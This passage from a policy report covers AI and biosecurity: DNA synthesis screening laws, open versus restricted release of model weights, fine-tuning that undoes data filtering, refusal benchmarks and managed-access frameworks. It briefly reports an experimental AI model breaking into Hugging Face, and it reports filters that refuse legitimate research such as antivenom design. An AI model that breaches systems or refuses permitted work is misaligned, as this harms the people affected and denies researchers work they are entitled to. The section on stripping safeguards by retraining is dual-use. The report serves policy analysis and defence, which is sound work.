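Endy also doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and suppliers cannot qualify without a verified screener. If NIST has verified only one or two screeners by October 2027, the government may have to choose between delaying the rule and leaving scientists with very few DNA suppliers.

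### Two orders under the new policy

Suppose that in November 2027 two laboratories each want the same gene from a dangerous virus. Both are developing a vaccine, and the gene is on NIST's list of sequences of concern. One is a university laboratory with a federal grant, and the other belongs to a start-up that has only private investors.

The university laboratory has to use an Adherent Supplier. The verified screener flags the gene and reports it to the authorities. The supplier confirms that the scientist works at the university and has a good reason to want the gene, ships it, and keeps the record until at least November 2035. If the scientist bought the gene from a cheaper supplier that didn't screen, the university could lose grants.

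The start-up can buy from any supplier. NTI finds nothing in the policy that requires suppliers to screen private customers, only a statement that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages" screening of all orders. The start-up may well choose the same supplier, which may check the order in the same way to avoid running two systems. But if that supplier questioned the order, the start-up could buy from a company that sells only to private customers and does no screening, and neither of them would have broken the policy.

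Other laws still apply to the start-up. The genomes of some viruses are select agents, so possessing them requires government permission regardless of who funds the work. Export controls cover some genetic material sent abroad. But many worrying sequences are not select agents, and no general rule requires screening when a private buyer in the United States orders them.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This figure understates the gap, because an honest start-up has little reason to avoid screening, but somebody planning an attack does and can choose to order without federal funding.

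The funding condition still helps get private orders screened. Federally funded scientists are such a large part of the market that most big suppliers will want to qualify, and many already screen all their customers. Esvelt hopes the policy will push the rest to do the same. But a supplier that specialises in private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

### Three bills in Congress

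U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would require sellers to screen orders regardless of who was paying for the research, so both orders in the example would go through the same checks. Foreign suppliers would also have to comply if they sold to American buyers.

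The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to update them at least every two years. It would create the official list of sequences of concern, with a fast way to add new ones. Auditors would check suppliers and test them at random with simulated suspicious orders. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problems, after which the attorney general could sue for up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from a company.

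The bill also addresses the problem that a customer may divide an order between several suppliers, which no single supplier can solve. Suppliers could send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that checks for connections while protecting customers' secrets. This partly answers Esvelt's worry about NSTM-6, though the system's usefulness would depend on how much Commerce required suppliers to submit.

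S. 3741 does not expressly require suppliers to keep records, although auditors could do little without them and Commerce might require them in its rules. The bill covers sales to people in the United States, so an American company could apparently skip the checks on a foreign customer's order unless export controls applied. Because its sponsors wrote it before NSTM-6 came out, the bill would replace only voluntary federal guidance. A supplier might therefore have to satisfy both NIST under the funding policy and Commerce under the statute, probably with much the same paperwork.

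The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), members introduced it on 31 August and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests it may cover the export sales that S. 3741 leaves out. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants Congress to combine them. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, and sales to both American and foreign customers. Commerce would write the rules and NIST would test the screeners. This division of work should also avoid the duplication.

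H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, is much narrower. Representatives Andrea Salinas and Richard McCormick introduced it in April 2025. It directs NIST to develop technical standards, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Standards alone would not make the start-up's supplier screen anything. The bill would still be useful because it would give NIST's work a basis in statute, whereas a future president could cancel NSTM-6 as easily as Trump cancelled the 2024 framework.

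NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, since this one is about to end. Some states may act sooner. Legislators in California and New York have introduced screening bills, although a similar attempt in Maryland failed in 2021 after a trade group argued for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws.

### Why AI companies want duties on DNA suppliers

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Other signatories included Meta's chief AI officer, Nobel laureates, former national security officials and executives of DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. The Foundation for American Innovation helped organise the letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

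The signatories call the evidence on the present danger from AI "genuinely mixed", but they expect that attackers will find it easier to get the knowledge they need. They add that people can support screening whatever they think of AI, since scientists and governments were worried about mail-order DNA long before chatbots existed. They also consider screening one of the least disruptive protections available.

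AI companies have further reasons to favor a screening law. Their own filters sometimes fail, and a careful DNA supplier might stop a user who has got past them. A supplier can also stop a user of an open-weight model, over whom no AI company has any control. The companies would not have to pay for the screening, and the law would not affect their models, release dates or revenue. Presumably this makes a letter supporting such a law easy for rivals to sign together.

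That convenience invites the criticism that AI companies are leaving others to deal with a danger that their own products increase. In the same month, OpenAI published a plan for federal AI law that would not have let the government block a release. Kato and colleagues do not discuss the letter, but their argument supports the criticism. They point out that decisions made in designing a sequence shape what reaches suppliers, and that duties on suppliers do not settle what the makers of design tools are responsible for. They want controlled access to the most capable tools and, where appropriate, safety evaluations by developers.

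Screening also misses some of the help that an AI model can give. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. A person who already has a natural pathogen may ask an AI model for advice on growing it, and only the AI company can refuse that request, because DNA suppliers don't see the conversation.

One reply to the critics is that many suppliers also want the law, even though they would have to carry out the checks. Several of the AI signatories, including Amodei and Altman, have since asked for rules on their own companies as well.

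The criticism is a weak argument against screening, because the start-up's unscreened order would be just as dangerous if every AI company behaved perfectly. It would be much stronger if Congress passed a screening law and then assumed it had also dealt with AI. Gronvall similarly calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

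### The cost to small suppliers

DNA has become steadily cheaper to make, but the expert time needed to review flagged orders has not. Most flagged orders turn out to be legitimate, and the supplier may spend more on reviewing one than it earns from the sale. Epstein and colleagues report complaints from suppliers that screening was taking up a growing share of the cost of short DNA orders.

Screening software need not be expensive. SecureDNA, which began as an MIT project, offers a free automated system that compares orders in encrypted form to keep both the customer's design and the list of dangerous sequences secret. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation, has a free open-source tool. Small suppliers can also pay an outside company to screen for them. They would still need somebody to deal with matches and talk to customers.

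Large suppliers can bear these costs more easily, so regulatory capture is a risk here too. Most of the suppliers lobbying for mandatory screening already do it, so a law would raise their competitors' costs more than their own. Businesses that sell screening could also gain, and the chief executive of one, Aclid, signed the open letter. Legislators should therefore check details such as whether NIST approves the free tools or only the commercial ones.

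Hopkins recommends clear public standards from NIST and a competitive market in outside screening, so that small suppliers do not have to build their own systems. Hopkins also warns that requiring outside screening too early could shrink the market. S. 3741 would ease the burden on suppliers by allowing Commerce to exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks, let suppliers fast-track established universities, and help suppliers with ambiguous results.

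Epstein and colleagues describe a view among some researchers that screening requirements are largely for show, because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. This argument is fair for the university scientist in the example, who would probably have behaved well without screening, but it is less convincing for a customer who gives a false name and has no institution.

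### Rules in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain has guidance but no general legal duty to screen. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the government expects of anyone who supplies, uses or passes on synthetic DNA or RNA, or who supplies benchtop synthesizers. Suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months, and both sides should keep records of sequences of concern for at least three years. There is no equivalent of the American funding condition, so a supplier that ignored the guidance would face little beyond damage to its reputation.

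The European Union is closer than the United States to a general legal duty to screen orders. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. The act would also cover benchtop synthesizers. National governments would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their global annual revenue. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt the act in 2027, which could be before Congress passes a screening law.

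The European penalty would also be lighter for small companies. A supplier with annual revenue of $2 million would risk a fine of at most $100,000 under the EU proposal, compared with damages of up to $750,000 under S. 3741. For a supplier with revenue of $400 million, the European maximum would be $20 million and the American maximum would still be $750,000.

New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory and leave the details to a regulator. It has stalled because the same bill would change the rules on genetically modified organisms, a much more controversial subject there. Supporters of S. 3741 have avoided that problem by keeping their bill mostly about synthesis.

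American rules may matter more abroad than any of these. Buyers in the United States make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so many foreign suppliers will accept American conditions to keep those customers. Suppliers that sell only within their own countries don't have this incentive. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen orders.

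*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without advertising it. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also calls for enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily work out which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy would make it harder for the public to check whether the 80% target had been met.

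## The argument over open and restricted release

Developers of open-weight models cannot control how people use them, so DNA screening serves as a backstop. People who agree about the biological risks disagree about whether developers should release such models at all.

### The case for openness

Scientists need to be able to repeat one another's work, which is easier with a model they can download and keep unchanged. A company can change a closed model at any time. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 398 risky biology questions to a range of models, then retested four closed ones in July, some weeks later. Three of the four had changed a lot. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67% to 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. A virologist might have good reason to ask some of those questions, so a project that was going well in May could have stalled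 by July.

The medical benefits are considerable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which mutations would help the virus spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues also describe a model that helped scientists design more stable versions of an H5N1 bird flu protein, which can improve vaccines. If a new virus appears, a laboratory with its own copy of a model can start adapting the model that day without asking a company for permission.

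Openness matters most to institutions with little money. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, compares several models' reports on the same laboratory method. The report from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, cost 5 cents, and the one from Claude Opus 5 cost $2.15. Openness also protects access, because nobody can take away a model that an institution has downloaded. When the US Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in June 2026, any university in Nairobi that relied on one of them would have had to stop work.

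Outsiders can also examine an open model properly. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* warns that limiting access to biological models may prevent some misuse but leaves people knowing less about what the models can do, which makes it harder to decide how to govern them.

The last argument is about power. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI systems. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* reports his view and gives an awkward example from computer security. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face last summer, the platform's staff tried to use commercial American models to analyse the attack. The models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Biologists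 investigating a suspicious outbreak could face the same problem.

### The case for restriction

A company can fix a mistake in how it safeguards a closed model. When Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained access to a model with no biological filters, it contained the problem within 90 minutes. It could not have done so if it had published the model's weights, because other people would have had their own copies.

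Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem. The research team includes researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no commercial reason to favour closed models.

These weaknesses are more serious in biology because one person could do enormous harm. If a million people download a model and one of them uses it to start a pandemic, the good behaviour of the other 999,999 does not make up for it, even though one misuse in a million would be an excellent record for most technologies. Evidence that most users are honest is therefore not very reassuring.

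Another argument for restricted release is caution. A developer cannot take back a model it has released openly, so if nobody is sure how dangerous the model is, the developer can keep it closed for now and still release it later.

Waiting can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying a vaccine. The danger may also be overstated. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, and recommended studying the whole chain from information to finished weapon. Models have improved greatly since then, but the laboratory trial with novices suggested that lack of practical skill was still an obstacle in 2025.

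The case for restricting release is therefore strongest for a few very capable models and tools, and weak for the many that could not help anyone cause a pandemic.

### The marginal-risk test

Both sides often argue in terms of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. The test is attractive because it doesn't count the risk from information that anyone could find in a library.

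Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a company wants to release one that scores 62. A supporter of the release would say that two more points are hardly worth worrying about. An opponent would reply that if five more companies used the same reasoning, and each released a model that scored two points higher than the last, the best open model would score 72. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases add up. One solution is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, as Anthropic does when it measures help with novel weapons against the best models of 2023.

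The two sides may also disagree about which models belong in the comparison. Suppose a closed model scores 75 and an open model scores 62. A supporter of open release could say that the open model adds nothing, because attackers can already get past the closed model's safeguards. An opponent could reply that the closed model's developer can ban those attackers and fix the weakness.

Finally, they may disagree about which score to use. Users can retrain an open-weight model, so its score at release may understate what it could be made to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced user could make it do, and therefore treating it as dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a closed model. If retraining would add 12 points, the company in the example should treat its model's score of 62 as 74.

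OpenAI applied the test in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI first trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology. It then compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI relied more on this comparison than it had for earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights.

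*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. A supporter of the release could accurately point out that attackers already had equivalent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and argue that it therefore changed little. A critic could point out, also accurately, that OpenAI had permanently given away a model nearly as capable as one it kept behind safeguards.

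The marginal-risk test works reasonably well for a single release but poorly for a long series of them. It also favors companies that don't release first, because once one company has released a dangerous model, every similar release looks harmless.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, which reports the estimate, notes that the true gap is probably larger because companies hold back their most capable closed models.

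Other estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, since developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

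The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability, and Moonshot said it would publish the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

These figures measure general or hacking ability. The gpt-oss result suggests that the gap in biology was already small in August 2025, at least on written tests. If open-weight models trail by as much as ten months in biology, by March 2026 they had reached the level at which Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

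Supporters of openness can conclude that safeguards on closed models achieve little, because an attacker only has to wait. Supporters of restriction can reply that ten months is useful if governments spend it on DNA screening and vaccines. That reply would be more convincing if governments worked faster. The latest US screening policy alone took 18 months to replace its predecessor.

### Whether filtering training data lasts

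If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model never learns it, and a user cannot recover it just by disabling the model's refusals. Such filtering is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models so far.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on several language models trained from scratch. The filter used a list of keywords to pick out documents that might contain sensitive biology, and in one version a small AI model then checked some of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of sensitive biology without harming their other abilities. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject, over ten times as many as earlier methods could resist. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool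 gave them.

Maiwald and colleagues calculate that ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning, which is a more serious obstacle for a novice than for a well-funded group.

Maiwald and colleagues then tried filtering on protein models, which developers usually release openly. They trained versions of ESM-2, a well-known family of protein models, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and almost as good on everything else. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

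However, most of the lost performance came from a single family of viruses, so the filter had little effect on some others. Retraining also restored almost all the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Chan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers retrained it on some of the missing data, which gave it a modest ability to identify virus variants that evade immunity.

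A newer method may last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left a subject out and also repeatedly pushed the model away from it during training. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. Restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much data as after filtering alone. The largest reported model was small by current standards, and 20 times a small cost may still be affordable. If the same ratio applied to the $80 protein model, an attacker would have to spend $1,600.

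Filtering deters casual misuse better than determined misuse. It also deprives honest users of the same knowledge, such as a vaccine designer who may need the predictions that the filter has made worse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that private developers currently have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open-weight models.

### The Global Risk Index

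RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the Global Risk Index to find out which biological AI tools deserve the most concern. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers collected 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give the figure as 1,107) in eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They chose 57 of the most advanced to assess in detail and scored each on how far its abilities could assist misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it.

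| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern; the index recommends action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Assess each tool individually |
| Remainder | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools classed as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers as a group were evidently not restricting riskier tools more than safer ones.

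The researchers deliberately chose the most advanced biological tools for the index, so it does not show that a quarter of all such tools are dangerous. A red rating is also a judgement about what a tool could contribute, and nobody has tested whether a malicious user would succeed with it. Even so, eight tools are few enough for a government to examine each one and talk to its developers. Restricting those eight would leave almost all of the field open, although people who already have copies would keep them.

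The index will also go out of date quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the researchers assessed them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement that will track new tools continuously and let developers estimate the risk of their own tools. The public will see summaries, and trusted governments will get the details.

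### When filters refuse legitimate researchers

Closed models are less useful to science if they refuse ordinary questions, and several 2026 studies show that some do. The benchmark by Marshall and colleagues includes 144 harmless questions as well as the 398 risky ones. Most of the 52 models they tested answered at least 98% of the harmless questions, but the strictest models refused more than a fifth.

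| Model | Weights | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 66% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the strictest open-weight model tested | Open | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| Least cautious model tested | Open | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from SecureBio, which also developed the benchmark. Newer models now compete with all of these, and a refusal rate doesn't measure whether the answers a model gives are correct. But the model with the lowest refusal rate alone answered 95% of the risky questions, so an attacker could avoid the stricter models.

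Many of the harmless questions that Claude refused were close to the boundary between safe and dangerous biology, where mistakes are more forgivable. The problem is worse in practical research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger. One of the legitimate tasks was to design molecules that bind to cobra venom, as a scientist developing an antivenom might. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Most agents refused the legitimate tasks more often than the dangerous ones.

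The filters seem to react to alarming words, since most refusals came from the company's separate filter before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the published tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal agent would accept every published task, since some involve dual-use methods. Still, a filter that stops antivenom research and misses a concealed hazard fails both to allow legitimate work and to block dangerous work.

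The share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of benign requests it refuses is a better measure of safety than its overall refusal rate. A model that refuses everything scores zero on this measure, as does one that refuses nothing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same protein-design tasks, with targets at three levels of risk, and found overall refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh for overall refusals.

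Companies can make their models better at answering harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November, though the model still refused more than four in ten.

Over-refusal also undermines biosecurity, because it sends honest scientists to models with fewer safeguards. In the comparison on bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to explain a method for preparing clinical samples, and the refusal cost half as much as DeepSeek's complete answer. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight reports 85% and Claude Opus 5's report 75%. The comparison used one question and one grader, so it is weak evidence about the models in general, but a researcher with a deadline would probably still switch to an open-weight model. Checking users' identities could let companies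 answer virologists while still refusing strangers.

### What governments have decided

The US government has mostly favoured openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. The report used the marginal-risk test and found too little evidence to justify restricting these models. It left open the possibility of later restrictions, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

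President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. It said the United States needed leading ones "founded on American values", left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes the plan as also warning that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens. To address this risk, the plan proposed screening DNA orders and evaluating frontier models, but no limit on publishing model weights.

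This is a coherent position if DNA screening works and covers everyone, but the American screening policy does not yet cover private customers.

The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. A developer qualifies if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. It then does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers of general-purpose models must keep for regulators and provide to businesses that build on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so an open model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally qualify and one trained with 10²⁶ would not.

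The EU's approach is sensible because it reduces paperwork for ordinary open models without exempting the most powerful ones. But the rules would be difficult to enforce after release, because withdrawing an open model from the European market would not stop existing copies from working.

China has not settled its position on open-weight models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance the two. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that some policy analysts expect tighter rules as Chinese models approach the frontier.

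### Models from other countries

Congress could forbid American developers to publish a dangerous model, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing an equivalent one that Americans could quickly download. Hall cites a Mozilla report that found seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August. Stoica doubts that American restrictions could keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

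Restrictions could also have a commercial cost. Williams (2026) argues in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States bet on leading through frontier models and could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A ban on American open models might push more users towards Chinese ones without making anyone safer.

This argument applies only if someone abroad is about to release an equivalent model. A country that is first to develop a dangerous capability can still delay its spread by keeping the model closed. The problem is also not purely Chinese, since Weidener and colleagues found that a company's region did not predict how often its models refused biology requests, though they tested only one European model.

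Export controls offer some help. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the usual example for large language models, but they are a much weaker chokepoint for biological AI tools. Zakaria explains that this is because developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and public data. The 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries.

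### A proposal for US-China cooperation

In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith starts from the fact that a pandemic would threaten both countries, whoever released the model that helped cause it. Goldsmith, who works on AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, makes two recommendations for the United States.

The first proposal is to build a stronger intelligence capability for biological threats, drawing on government agencies, companies and foreign partners. This would include monitoring open-source communities and hidden parts of the internet for signs that people were collaborating on harmful biological models, and the United States would be willing to exchange information with China. The second proposal is to agree on standards for checking whether commercial and research laboratories are developing dangerous agents. The United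 States would begin with its allies and seek China's participation in good faith.

Sharing intelligence would be difficult. Each country would be reluctant to explain how it knew something, because a method that can find a terrorist's laboratory might also reveal a government's. Goldsmith also concedes that nobody can search the whole internet. Shared laboratory standards seem more achievable, partly because large Chinese DNA suppliers already belong to the same screening consortium as American ones.

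Neither recommendation would limit what a developer may publish. To set such limits, the two governments would need to agree on tests that developers would run for pandemic-related capabilities before releasing a model's weights. They could start from the voluntary thresholds that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI have published, and discuss the tests in a bilateral dialogue on AI. The United States announced the dialogue, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to Axios. Persuading companies to hold back a model that failed the tests would be harder, because Chinese developers have won much of their market by giving their models away.

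## Tiered access to biological AI tools and data

Managed access is a middle option between publishing a biological tool for everyone and keeping it private. The developer gives the tool only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Biologists already accept mild versions of this. GISAID, the database through which they shared millions of coronavirus genomes, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download its weights.

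*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a proposal for NTI, builds on these precedents. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for the data used to train such tools. Under both proposals, most biological tools and data would remain open.

### NTI's four risk levels

The NTI framework gives each tool a risk level from 1 to 4. The checks on a user depend on that level and on whether the user downloads everything (code, training data and weights) or works through an API, an interface that sends requests to a model on the host's computers. Because the host keeps control of the model, API users face only the checks required to download a tool one level lower.

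| Risk level | Example | Who may download everything | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Verified users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Verified users with a reason | Verified users |
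| 4 (high) | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | Verified users with a specific project | Verified users with a reason |

Ideally, specialists who understand how people develop biological weapons would help assess each tool, but many developers have no access to them. Carter and Butchello therefore adapt a list of misuse scenarios from the Global Risk Index and ask developers how far their tool could contribute to any of them. The level can rise if the tool draws on new experimental data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across a wide range of organisms.

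The framework has no scoring formula, so two developers could rate the same tool differently. Each also has a reason to prefer the lower rating, which means less paperwork and more users. A rating may also become wrong after release if someone retrains the tool, as researchers did with Evo 2.

### Checking users and watching what they do

At the lowest level of checks, an automated system confirms the user's email address or phone number, and the developer confirms that the user belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in the tools. If access requires a reason, users must also give stronger proof of identity, such as by showing government identification or joining a video call. The developer looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, it can also check grant documents or contact a colleague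 who knows about the plans.

For dangerous orders, DNA suppliers often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for AI tools because the tools supply only information, but they suggest extra oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots.

None of these checks can reveal an applicant's intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who would probably have passed every check. Overseeing users after approval is therefore as important as vetting them. An API host can monitor the number and pattern of requests, question unusually heavy users, and refuse requests that involve high-risk pathogens. Carter and Butchello concede that many of these monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

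Once users have downloaded a tool, the developer mostly has to rely on a licence to restrict sharing. At level 2 the licence would let users share the tool only with other verified users, and at levels 3 and 4 it would forbid sharing altogether. A licence does little to stop someone planning a crime, which is a good reason to offer the riskiest tools only through an API.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

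Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from it. The name comes from laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated. Each BDL adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | What a user needs | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Nothing | Optional monitoring |
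| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts about unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | An accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for the particular use | A secure research environment |
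| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance | Stricter controls in the secure environment, including facial recognition |

In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is held and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY does this with health records in England. If a team trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights also stay in the environment.

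Because the proposal focuses on pandemics, Levels 1 to 4 cover only viruses, so data on crops, human genes and even the anthrax bacterium would fall under BDL-0. The restrictions would also apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want them to stay narrow because open data speeds up research and lets scientists check one another's work. They also think controlling a small amount of data could make it safer to publish models, since an attacker would find it harder to get the data needed to retrain one.

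The filtering experiments with protein models give some support for focusing controls on data, and the developers of ESM3 got a similar result when they left out viral proteins. The higher levels depend on the less certain assumption that models need laboratory measurements linking a virus's sequence to its behaviour. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this for the most dangerous properties, the strictest controls will protect the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the levels.

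### One university team under both schemes

A university team might want to predict which animal viruses could spread to new species of livestock. To do this, it might want to train a model on another laboratory's recent measurements of how strongly certain viral proteins attach to the cells of different animals.

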